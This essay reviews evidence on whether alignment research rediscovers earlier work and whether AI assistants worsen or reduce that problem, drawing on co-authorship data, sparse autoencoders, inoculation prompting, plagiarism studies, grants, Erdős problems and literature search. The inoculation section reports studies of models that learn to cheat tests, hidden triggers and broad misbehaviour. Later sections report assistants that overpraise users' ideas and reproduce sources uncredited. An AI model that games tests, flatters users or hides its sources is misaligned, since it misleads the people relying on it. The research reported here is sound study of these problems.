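In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities. Ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as biased decisions, while safety researchers concentrate on robustness, control and catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. By this score, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed.

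Roytburg and Miller's network links people who have written papers together. They left out citations, which they considered a noisier sign of contact. Among authors with at least two papers, they report a *homophily* of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of links join two people from the same community. Homophily is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. When they linked papers that shared authors, it was 71.2%.

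The overall figure covers less than it seems to. Let $a$ be the number of safety–safety links and $b$ the number of ethics–ethics links for every link between the two communities. Then

$$\frac{a}{a+1}=0.735, \qquad \frac{b}{b+1}=0.682, \qquad \frac{a+b}{a+b+1}=0.831$$

with $a \approx 2.77$ and $b \approx 2.14$. The last result matches the reported 83.1%, and the same arithmetic reproduces the 71.2% for papers. It works only if the calculation leaves out every link to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. So the division is real among people who work purely on one side, where random pairing would give a homophily of about 50%, but half of the regular authors have worked on both or on something in between.

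Even a complete division between the two communities would not show that they duplicate each other's work. People can read work by strangers, and Casper believed that Olah and colleagues knew the entanglement literature without having written any of it. Separated groups may also drift toward different questions. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists' citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year of the war, which suggests that the scientists were diverging rather than making the same discoveries.

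Keywords are also unreliable for finding relabeled ideas. A safety paper that gave an old ethics idea a new name would probably score as pure safety, so the repeated idea would look like two separate topics. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and blog posts, so their sample misses much of the work that Casper and Chan complained about.

### Sparse autoencoders

Histories of particular methods give more direct evidence. The *sparse autoencoder* became one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability in 2023. It is meant to undo superposition by finding the features that a layer has packed into too few neurons. Given the layer's activity $h$, it computes a longer list of feature strengths $f$ and uses them to rebuild the activity as $\hat h$:

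$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes a bad reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. Three feature directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, add up to zero, so the activity $d_1$ also equals $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the second term is lower for the description with one feature.

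This is a form of *dictionary learning*, in which an algorithm learns a set of basic elements and describes each piece of data as a combination of a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in 1996 to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied it to word vectors in 2016 and found about 2,000 elements, a handful of which could account for the different senses of a word. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied it to the internal activity of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Each step reused a known method on new data, and an inventor of the method took part in the last one.

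The alignment community published its contribution openly from the start. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suggested using dictionary learning to untangle superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted early results with sparse autoencoders on the Alignment Forum, mostly on artificial data. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, applied the method to small language models in a September 2023 paper. About three weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their own paper on a one-layer model, which cited the September paper.

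In their 2023 papers, two groups simultaneously discovered that the features a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model are much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. They reused an existing method whose name was already common in machine learning. Both were carrying out a plan that Anthropic had published the year before, so they did not come up with the idea independently. Cunningham and colleagues cited Yun's paper and said that Sharkey's post had motivated their own work, so this was not rediscovery. A critic could fairly say that Yun and colleagues had already shown much of this in 2021, but the alignment researchers did not hide that earlier work.

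### Inoculation prompting

Two groups published on *inoculation prompting* in October 2025. Both trained models on examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used programming answers that could teach a model to write code but cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. Before training, they added a request for this cheating to each question. When tested without the request, the model cheated less than one trained on the unaltered questions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers in capitalized Spanish under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

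Tan and colleagues suggest that the added instruction makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. The penalty for each training example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 50%, the penalty falls from 4.6 to 0.7.

| | Wichers and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
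|---|---|---|
| **Where the instruction goes** | User's message | System prompt, which sets the model's general behavior |
| **Main models** | Small open models | GPT-4.1, with repeats on open models |
| **Unwanted behavior** | Cheating on tests, flattery, reliance on a misleading cue, abusive replies | Broad misbehavior after narrow training, hidden triggers, traits passed on through unrelated data |
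| **Weakness found** | Some models became more willing to misbehave when asked | Some later prompts could still bring the behavior back |

Each paper cites the other as concurrent work. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgments that Daniel Tan suggested the name when they discovered that the groups were testing the same idea. The groups made the discovery simultaneously, gave each other full credit, and agreed on one term. A third team, which included Wichers, published a version for reinforcement learning that month as "recontextualization", so a second name is in use anyway.

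The duplication was useful. Wichers and colleagues checked that the models still learned the intended skills, and Tan and colleagues tested defenses against hidden triggers. Both groups found that the unwanted behavior could return on request, which is more convincing than the same result from one group. But Samuel Marks of Anthropic advised Wichers's group, and Tan's group thanked him for feedback, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two unconnected groups.

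The technique had precursors too. Tan had co-written an earlier paper on models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code, in which the effect weakened if the user had asked for the code for educational reasons. Tan and colleagues now treat that as a kind of inoculation. Wichers and colleagues cite *hindsight experience replay*, a 2017 method for training robots. When a robot misses its target, the method changes the goal in the training record to the place the robot reached, so the failure becomes a correct example of reaching that place. Inoculation prompting also rewrites the request to fit the behavior, but the 2017 researchers wanted the robot to learn from the altered record, whereas the 2025 researchers wanted to stop a behavior from spreading. Calling inoculation prompting "just hindsight replay" would therefore rest on the sort of partial match that Chan had in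 mind.

### What a count would need

These two histories don't support the charge, but I would not estimate a rate from them, because both methods are famous and well-known work attracts people who supply missing references.

Casper, Chan, and Saphra and Wiegreffe don't give a rate of rediscovery, and Roytburg and Miller measured something else. There may be no published count of rediscovery in alignment.

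Counts in other fields mostly cover near-simultaneous work. In the 1966 survey that Clancy reviews, 63% of academics said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. For later reinvention, Clancy gives a rough upper estimate of 8% of patented inventions over a decade, but is unsure what to make of it. Bikard's *Idea twins* (2020) presents an automatic method for listing simultaneous discoveries. As Clancy explains, it looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side. The method could well find the two inoculation papers in time, but it would miss unacknowledged repackaging, because nobody cites the forgotten paper next to the new one.

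A proper count would start with a random sample, so that famous cases and the critics' favorite examples have no special weight. Drawing that sample first requires a definition of alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three uses of the term: making AI do its tasks reliably, preventing harm to society, and preventing AI from taking over. The complaints about reinvention mostly concern researchers with the third aim, and a sample drawn from every paper that mentions "alignment" would consist mostly of other work. The sample should also include forum posts, in proportion to how much research appears there.

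Two experts would then search separately for prior art to each paper's main idea, with a fixed number of hours and the same broad reference pool. At least one should come from a neighboring field. Having two searchers also gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose that in 200 papers one expert finds prior art for 30 and the other for 24, with 18 papers in common. If their searches are independent, the estimated total is

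$$\frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

The two experts found 36 precedents between them, so both missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because both will tend to find the obvious precedents and miss the obscure ones.

Next, raters would judge each pair without knowing which field either paper comes from or who found the match. Technical terms would reveal the field, so someone should first describe both ideas in neutral language. The raters would decide whether the older work contains the same idea, part of it, or only the same question, as with finite factored sets. Some pairs should be decoys that share only a topic, to show how readily raters see a false match. A separate check would record whether the newer paper credits the older one, and asking its authors about the older work could help distinguish rediscovery from relabeling.

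The same procedure has to be run on a comparison field, such as another young branch of machine learning, using papers of similar age and type. Without that comparison, there is no way to tell whether a rate of 10% in alignment is alarming or ordinary. The sample also has to be large. Two hundred papers from each field would be enough to distinguish rates of 20% and 10%, but not 6% and 3%. Detecting that smaller difference four times out of five would take about 750 papers from each field. At four hours per search and two searches per paper, the searches would take 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person, before any rating begins.

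## The case that AI assistants make the problem worse

The argument that AI assistants make the problem worse has four steps. A language model reproduces an idea without its source, and fluent rewording hides the resemblance to the earlier work. An agreeable assistant then tells the user that the idea is new. Because assistants also make papers faster to write, people can turn many more such ideas into papers.

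The argument works even if AI-generated ideas are no less original than human ones. Suppose researchers submit $N$ papers and a share $q$ of them repackage earlier work. Reviewers have a *catch rate* of $c$, the share of non-novel ideas that they reject. The number of repackaged papers that get through is

$$N q\,(1-c)$$

If there are 1,000 papers, of which $q$ = 10% repackage earlier work, and $c$ = 50% of those are caught, 50 go undetected. If easier writing doubles the number of papers and rewording cuts $c$ to 25%, 150 go undetected, even though $q$ is unchanged.

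### How an old idea comes to look new

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) uses "automated plagiarism" to mean misattribution caused by how a model generates text, whatever the researcher intended. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already extracted word-for-word passages of training data from language models. Mossel expects models to reproduce ideas and proofs too, usually reworded, and infers that much recent literature contains automated plagiarism. This is a prediction, since Carlini's experiments measured copied text and Mossel did not count copied ideas. Asking the model for its sources may not help, because it sometimes invents them.

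Rewording can defeat software that looks for matching text. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal's associate editor describes handling more than 20 manuscripts that were AI rewrites of published studies. The manuscripts closely followed the originals' structure, methods and even tables, but had abnormally little text in common with them. They are good evidence of how much rewording can hide, but because the people who submitted them probably meant to deceive, they don't show how often honest researchers repackage work by accident.

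Mossel also describes how a cautious assistant can mislead its user. The model usually avoids claiming a discovery. When the user asks whether a result is known, it reports that it searched and found nothing, and the user announces the result as new. The model's report may be accurate, but the user has treated a failed search as proof of novelty.

### AI-assisted "breakthroughs"

In 2025, a LessWrong post warned people who thought they had made a scientific breakthrough with an AI assistant that they probably had not. Researchers were receiving many such claims. The author advised readers to describe the project to a leading model that had played no part in it, ask how valid and novel it was, and then state a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove.

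One commenter tried the suggested prompt on a draft essay arguing that aging is largely a side effect of how the body suppresses cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced several paragraphs of praise, along with a note that the individual ideas were not new. GPT-5 rated the novelty as moderate. Claude Opus 4.1 rated it 2 out of 10 because biologists had studied this trade-off for decades. Another commenter remembered hearing something similar at conferences on aging and found an article about it with a single search.

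The wording of the request mattered as well. GPT-5 Pro ranked a long AI-generated text above several well-known essays, but dismissed it as crank work when the text's owner asked the model to filter out cranks. Someone else recommended asking "Is there prior art?" instead of "Is this novel?", arguing that models answer yes to the second question too readily. That advice is sensible, but if the older work uses different words, it leads to the failed search that Mossel worries about.

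These are anecdotes, and the post was mainly about invalid work, such as formulas that add quantities in different units. The anecdotes support the claim that assistants overpraise, but they are weaker evidence of how often a user's sound idea is already someone else's. One story does show how writing that takes little effort to produce can add to reviewers' work. A commenter recognized their own project in the warning and felt crushed, but carried on. The experts they wrote to never replied, so they decided to prepare a paper for peer review, where someone would have to read it.

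### Fifty AI-generated research documents

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) is the most direct test of the argument's first two steps. Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents in natural language processing.

They generated 36 of the documents themselves, three on each of 12 topics, using an AI agent from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). The agent retrieves related papers and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas, with instructions not to copy the retrieved papers or build on them. The other 14 documents were examples that earlier teams had published to showcase their systems. Some came from Si and colleagues and the rest from the AI Scientist, a system by the company Sakana AI that writes complete papers.

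Thirteen experts took part. Twelve of them each received five of the new proposals, chose the three closest to their own expertise, and searched for earlier work. The instructions told them to presume that there was plagiarism to find, and they often spent over an hour on one proposal. Two experts handled the 14 showpieces. All of them used the same scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **5** | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step |
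| **4** | The method borrows a significant part from two or three earlier papers |
| **3** | The method is fairly similar to earlier work, without an exact match |
| **2** | The method slightly resembles earlier work |
| **1** | The method is completely new |

The experts gave 18 documents a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed that 12 of these, or 24% of the 50 documents, were copied. Another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work, and only two documents were completely new. The copied documents did not credit their sources and had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that produced them.

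Asking the source authors was a useful safeguard, because a single expert's judgment was often too harsh. In the peer-review discussion of their paper, Gupta and Pruthi reported that source authors lowered the experts' scores by one point in 33% of cases and by two or more in 22%, although one might expect people to be quick to see their own work in someone else's.

The sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of 50 documents, a rate of 24% would be compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 37%, and the same agent had produced 40 of these 50. The total also includes ten of the showpieces, which Tarun Gupta examined first, scoring six at 4 or 5. Depending on how many of those six the source authors confirmed, the rate among the remaining 40 documents was between 15% and 30%. Gupta and Pruthi regard 24% as a lower bound because a second expert might have found sources that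 the first one missed. That is reasonable, but telling the experts to presume plagiarism would tend to raise the rate.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job of detecting copying. They had GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each deliberately disguising one known paper. They then tried GPT and Claude models with and without a search engine for papers, the research assistant OpenScholar, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin. None detected the copying reliably unless given the source paper, so the main obstacle was finding that paper.

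### The resonance graph

One of the matched pairs shows how a new name can hide an old method. The AI-generated proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is about estimating how confident a language model should be in an answer. Gupta and Pruthi matched it to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues.

| Step | The AI-generated proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | Generate several lines of reasoning for one question | Generate several answers to one question |
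| **Compare** | Have the model judge how well each line agrees with the others | Score how similar in meaning each pair of answers is |
| **Connect** | Build a "resonance graph" that links lines of reasoning by their agreement | Build a graph that links answers by their similarity |
| **Score** | Compute uncertainty from how well connected the graph is | Compute uncertainty from how well connected the graph is |

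In one of Lin's versions, the uncertainty for $m$ answers with pairwise similarities $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 is

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

If a model answers "Paris" three times, every similarity is 1 and $U$ is 0. If it answers "Paris" twice and "Lyon" once, and the two cities have a similarity of 0, the sum is 5 and $U$ is 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44. The AI-generated proposal applies the same reasoning to both an answer and the steps behind it. A generous reader could call that an extension, but a human author who proposed it without citing Lin would have to explain the omission.

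Si and colleagues had included this proposal in their paper as an example. One of their reviewers wrote that they had looked for the idea in earlier work without finding it, and singled out the graph as unfamiliar. The word "resonance" would not lead anyone to Lin's paper.

### Why other experts rated AI ideas as more novel

Si and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each on a topic in natural language processing, and had their AI agent write proposals on the same topics. Software then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that reviewers could not tell who had written them. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average novelty score was 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the AI ideas, and 5.81 for a third group, the agent's best ideas as picked by a person. The difference held across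 several statistical tests.

Both results can be true because the reviewers and the experts had different tasks. Si's reviewers spent about 32 minutes on each proposal and also had to rate its feasibility, likely effectiveness and appeal. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea was not new. But a reviewer who is not looking for a source mostly judges whether an idea seems familiar, and renaming an idea makes it seem less familiar.

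An average can also hide a minority of copies. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas were copies that the reviewers had given an ordinary score of 5.64, and suppose a proper search would have reduced each of those to 2. The AI average would fall to

$$0.76 \times 5.64 + 0.24 \times 2 \approx 4.77$$

which is slightly below the human average. The human average would probably fall too if someone searched equally hard for the sources of the human ideas.

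The human ideas may have been a weak standard. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, but a reviewer who saw one or two of them could not have noticed the repetition. Automated alignment researchers that share a model could repeat themselves in the same way.

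Judgments of a proposal also change once somebody tries it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, and each spent more than 100 hours doing so. When other experts reviewed the resulting short papers without knowing where the ideas came from, the human ideas scored higher than the AI-generated ones on many measures. The experiment tested how well the ideas worked and did not include a search for prior art, but it is another reason to be wary of first impressions.

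### No equal search of human proposals

Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined no human-written proposals. A peer reviewer objected that this made it impossible to tell whether AI systems copy more than people do. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet go through old reviews of 990 papers submitted to four conferences and extract any complaint that would correspond to a 4 or 5. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% and were about 3% overall.

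This is a poor substitute because the conference reviewers had not been told to presume plagiarism, were judging the rest of the paper at the same time, and did not check with source authors. Reviewers working under similar conditions failed to find the source of the resonance graph, so the conference reviewers probably missed some human copying too. The comparison therefore cannot separate any difference between people and machines from the large difference in how hard anyone looked for copying.

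The 24% is therefore evidence that this kind of agent often repackages earlier work, but it doesn't show that the agent does so more often than human researchers do. The 49 human proposals from Si's study would have made a good control group, because they covered similar topics in the same template and style. An expert could have searched for the sources of both sets without knowing which proposals humans had written.

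The result also comes from ordinary language-model research. Safety was one of the seven topics in Si and colleagues' study and accounted for five of the 49 human ideas, but these findings don't give a rate for alignment. An alignment researcher who uses a similar agent therefore has good reason to search for prior art but can't reliably estimate how often the search should find any.

### US grant proposals

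Wider evidence comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of federal research funding published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August. The study covers about 5,700 confidential proposals that two universities submitted to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2021 and 2025, and the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies awarded.

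To estimate AI use, they took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. The two versions use some words at different rates. For each later abstract, they estimated the share $\alpha$ of its sentences that a language model had altered, by finding the value that makes the abstract's sentences $s_i$ most likely:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}(s_i) + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}(s_i)\big]$$

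From 2023 onward, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with an $\alpha$ near zero and the other with an $\alpha$ of roughly 10 to 15%.

For distinctiveness, they converted each abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that software assigns so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They then took the average distance between an abstract's vector $v_i$ and the vectors $v_j$ of all $n$ projects that the same agency had funded in the previous year:

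$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

and ranked the abstracts from each agency and year by this distance.

Qian and colleagues found that grant abstracts with more AI use were less distinctive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. They compared each scientist's grants only with that scientist's other grants, so the result does not simply reflect scientists with less distinctive work using more AI. When they had a model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, distinctiveness hardly changed, so AI phrasing alone can't explain the drop.

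Qian and colleagues point out that the study does not establish cause and effect. Scientists may well write their daring proposals themselves and give the routine ones to an assistant. Applicants to the NIH do have an incentive to use AI, since the same increase in AI use was associated with about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding there. Yifan Qian told Kellogg Insight (*AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, 2026) that AI may help individual applicants even as their ideas converge.

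Convergence is also different from repackaging. The study measured average distance from other grants, which cannot detect replication, although Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported that AI use had led to ideas that "often replicate prior projects". A near-copy of one grant on an unusual subject would count as distinctive because it would be far from almost all the others, while an original proposal on a popular subject would count as ordinary. The study is good evidence that AI-assisted proposals are slightly closer to the center of what agencies already fund, but it provides almost no evidence about how many repeat a particular project.

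### Erdős problems

In mathematics it is easier to tell whether an AI system has repeated earlier work, because two solutions to the same problem prove the same statement. Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems from the papers of the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. "Open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and found none. The label is not very reliable. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 helped them find published solutions to ten problems that nobody had marked as solved.

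In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that were then open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe the result. The agent's own checks left 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct ones, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The other 13 fell into four groups:

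| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| **Aletheia solved the problem and nobody found an earlier solution** | 2 |
| **Aletheia solved one part and nobody found an earlier solution** | 3 |
| **Aletheia solved the problem and people then found an earlier solution** | 3 |
| **Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution** | 5 |

The team had earlier counted nine new solutions instead of five. The number fell as they and outside experts searched the literature further, which was the longest and hardest part of the project. By April 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) listed four problems as newly solved and nine as already solved, which is consistent with one more earlier solution having been found.

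Problem 397 shows how small some of these results are. Write $C(n)$ for the number of ways to choose $n$ things from $2n$. Erdős and others had asked whether only finitely many products of such numbers are equal when all the values of $n$ are different. The answer is no, since for every whole number $a \ge 2$,

$$C(a)\,C(2a+2)\,C(c) = C(a+1)\,C(2a)\,C(c+1), \qquad c = 8a^2 + 8a + 1$$

For $a = 2$ this gives $c = 49$. The ratio of $C(2)\,C(6)$ to $C(3)\,C(4)$ is 5,544/1,400 = 3.96, as is the ratio of $C(50)$ to $C(49)$. Aletheia found a counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro combined with another AI system later found the same one independently. Then someone noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

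Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning on the three rediscovered problems and found no sign that it had taken the solutions directly from the earlier sources. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solutions in training. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which AI reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source. It resembles what Merton called cryptomnesia, but it is harder to check, because a person can at least look through their own books, while nobody outside the company can search a commercial model's training data.

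The pattern continued as more people joined in. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in mathematician Terence Tao's public wiki tracking AI work on these problems. By the end of June 2026, AI systems had produced results on 57 problems with little human involvement and no known comparable earlier work. On another 24, people found comparable work afterward. So about 30% of these apparently new results had a precedent, and that share can still rise if people find earlier sources for more of them.

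A result can also be new and still draw heavily on earlier work. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, looked for one to Problem 728 and found none. Yet Kevin Barreto, who helped produce the AI solution, stresses that it closely follows earlier human arguments, and Feng and colleagues trace its inspiration to the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

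It would be a mistake to apply the 30% to alignment. Many Erdős problems were open only because nobody had paid them much attention, and Feng and colleagues think human mathematicians rarely publish redundant results of this kind because they would not bother to publish anything so simple. But these cases were visible partly because Bloom's site gives each problem a number and a fixed statement, so KoishiChan and others know exactly what to look for. A proposal for overseeing AI agents has no such statement, and the earlier work it repeats may be about robots.

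### Older models and human habits

Defenders of AI assistants can object that some of the evidence is out of date. Gupta and Pruthi studied documents from 2024 and early 2025, mostly written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models are far more capable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all produced by its model Astra with computer-checked proofs. A model that solves a problem after many specialists have failed is doing more than rewording a published answer.

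This is a good reply to anyone who thinks language models can only recombine what they have read, but a weaker one to the worry about credit. A computer-checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but Feng and colleagues note that such checking cannot reveal whether someone proved it before. Specialists would also recognize an old solution to a famous problem much sooner than one to an obscure problem, and most research ideas are closer to the obscure kind. Better models may search for earlier work more thoroughly, but they may also be better at rewording it.

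Newer models raise a further problem if companies train them on users' conversations. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on credit in mathematics, quotes the concern that an AI system could suggest one researcher's half-finished work to another. A literature search would not catch this, because the first researcher has not yet published the work.

The other main reply is that people repeat earlier work too. The team behind the AI Scientist told its critics that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions common among human authors. They have a point, since biologists complain about missing citations much as alignment researchers do, and Chan found that many human-written related-work sections misrepresent the papers they cite. Nobody can say that the AI systems did worse without searching human proposals just as thoroughly.

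Gupta and Pruthi replied that even an equal rate would be a problem, because AI makes plagiarized work much easier to produce and could overwhelm reviewers. At one hour per proposal, an expert could check about 40 in a working week, while the agent in Si's study generated 4,000 ideas on each topic.

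## The case that AI assistants can fix it by searching the literature

No researcher can read everything relevant, so proponents of AI assistants see rediscovery as largely a failure of search. The person who needs an earlier paper doesn't know that it exists or what its field calls the idea. Barbier, Green and Draper (2022), in *The need for open access and natural language processing*, made a version of this argument before ChatGPT existed. "Scientists simply cannot keep up," they wrote, so machines should help with the reading. Some of them had already used software to sort more than 500,000 abstracts by subject. Today's assistants can go further, because they can search robotics, economics and neuroscience in one session and learned some of each field's vocabulary in training.

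Some of the best evidence that AI assistants can find earlier work comes from mathematics, where GPT-5 helped to find published solutions to ten Erdős problems. But making earlier work easier to find does not help people who never look for it. For instance, overlap between US patent applications fell only slightly after the patent office began publishing pending applications. An assistant that searches for earlier work without being asked might help people who never look more than another database would.

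### How a literature-grounded assistant works

Suppose a researcher asks whether anyone has made an AI agent stop and consult a person when several copies of it disagree. A language model starts by rewriting the question as several queries, such as "robot asks for help when controllers disagree" and "disagreement as a stopping rule". *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, distinguishes between writing all the queries at once, which is faster, and writing them in sequence, so that each can draw on earlier results. Writing them in sequence is valuable in a search for prior art because if an early result contains the term "committee stopping", the next query can use it.

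Software then looks for matching documents in two ways. A keyword search finds texts that share words with the query. The other method compares *embeddings*, vectors like those that Qian and colleagues computed for grant abstracts, which are similar for texts with similar meanings even if the texts have few words in common. The software computes a vector $p$ for every passage in advance and a vector $q$ for the query, and returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity,

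$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

This comparison is fast but crude, because the model computed each passage's vector without the question as input. The assistant therefore takes perhaps a hundred of the best candidates and uses another model to score each one again, this time together with the question. This step, called *reranking*, would be far too slow for millions of passages.

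The language model writes its answer from the top passages and attaches one to each claim. A checker, often another language model, then compares each claim with its passage. If the passage does not support the claim, the assistant can correct the claim, delete it or search again.

*Medea*, which presents an AI agent for drug discovery, describes a working system for searching the literature. A language model extracts search terms from the user's request, and the software sends them to two large indexes of papers at the same time. It then merges the results and removes duplicates by comparing titles and identification numbers. A language model scores each remaining paper for relevance and type of study, and a tool based on the research assistant OpenScholar writes a report from those that pass. The duplicate check removes repeated records of one paper, but it would keep two papers that present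 the same idea under different titles.

These steps work well for claims about what a paper contains, but less well for the claim that nobody has tried something, because no passage can support that claim. An assistant can at most list its queries and the collections it searched, so that the researcher can judge how strongly an empty result suggests that nobody has tried the idea.

### OpenScholar and its successors

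Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, built OpenScholar to answer scientific questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that they tested it using 3,000 questions and 250 long answers by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Software scored the tested systems' answers for accuracy, writing and relevance, and 16 scientists compared some of them with the experts' answers.

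The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time, practically a tie. The figure rose to 70% when the team ran the same search and citation steps with GPT-4o, a much larger model, but it was only 32% for GPT-4o on its own. So most of the gain came from the search, not the model.

Length probably helped too. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while the experts' averaged 424, and the researchers attributed the preference mainly to greater breadth and depth. Breadth is useful in a search for prior art, but judging whether an answer is good, as the scientists did, is different from checking whether it missed a paper. Nature Asia (2026) reported that the developers say such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis.

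*Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the system and the models in it date from 2024. By publication, the project had led to newer tools. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains that OpenScholar laid the groundwork for ScholarQA, which now writes reports inside Asta, Ai2's research assistant. Another successor, DR Tulu, searches in several steps.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) compared Asta with other systems on more than 2,400 research problems. It gave many of the systems the same collection of papers and blocked anything newer than a set date, so that a system could not score higher just by having a better collection to search. Language models graded the long answers against rubrics that covered content and citations. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the literature tasks.

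| Task | Test questions | Best Asta tool | General agent using GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Write a long, cited answer in computer science** | 100 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| **Find papers that answer a biology question** | 75 | 90.7 | 82.7 |
| **Find papers for a difficult computer science query** | 267 | 39.7 | 26.4 |

The version of OpenScholar in the comparison scored 58.0 on the long answers but cost less than half a cent per question. Ai2 built both the test and the Asta tools, but two commercial products, Elicit and SciSpace, also scored about 85 on the long answers.

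The bottom row is more relevant to rediscovery than the top one. A good answer needs only enough suitable papers to support it, so leaving one out may do little harm, but a search for prior art fails if it misses the one paper that contains the idea. Bragg and colleagues regarded paper-finding as far from solved. Their tests used models from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, so the scores are most useful for showing which task is harder.

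Coverage is a particular problem for alignment. Akari Asai, who led the OpenScholar work, said an early version that used Google's search data might "pull from a blog post randomly", which is one reason the team limited the tool to scientific papers. That restriction is sensible in biomedicine, but in alignment it leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the early results on sparse autoencoders appeared.

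### Searching for "superposition"

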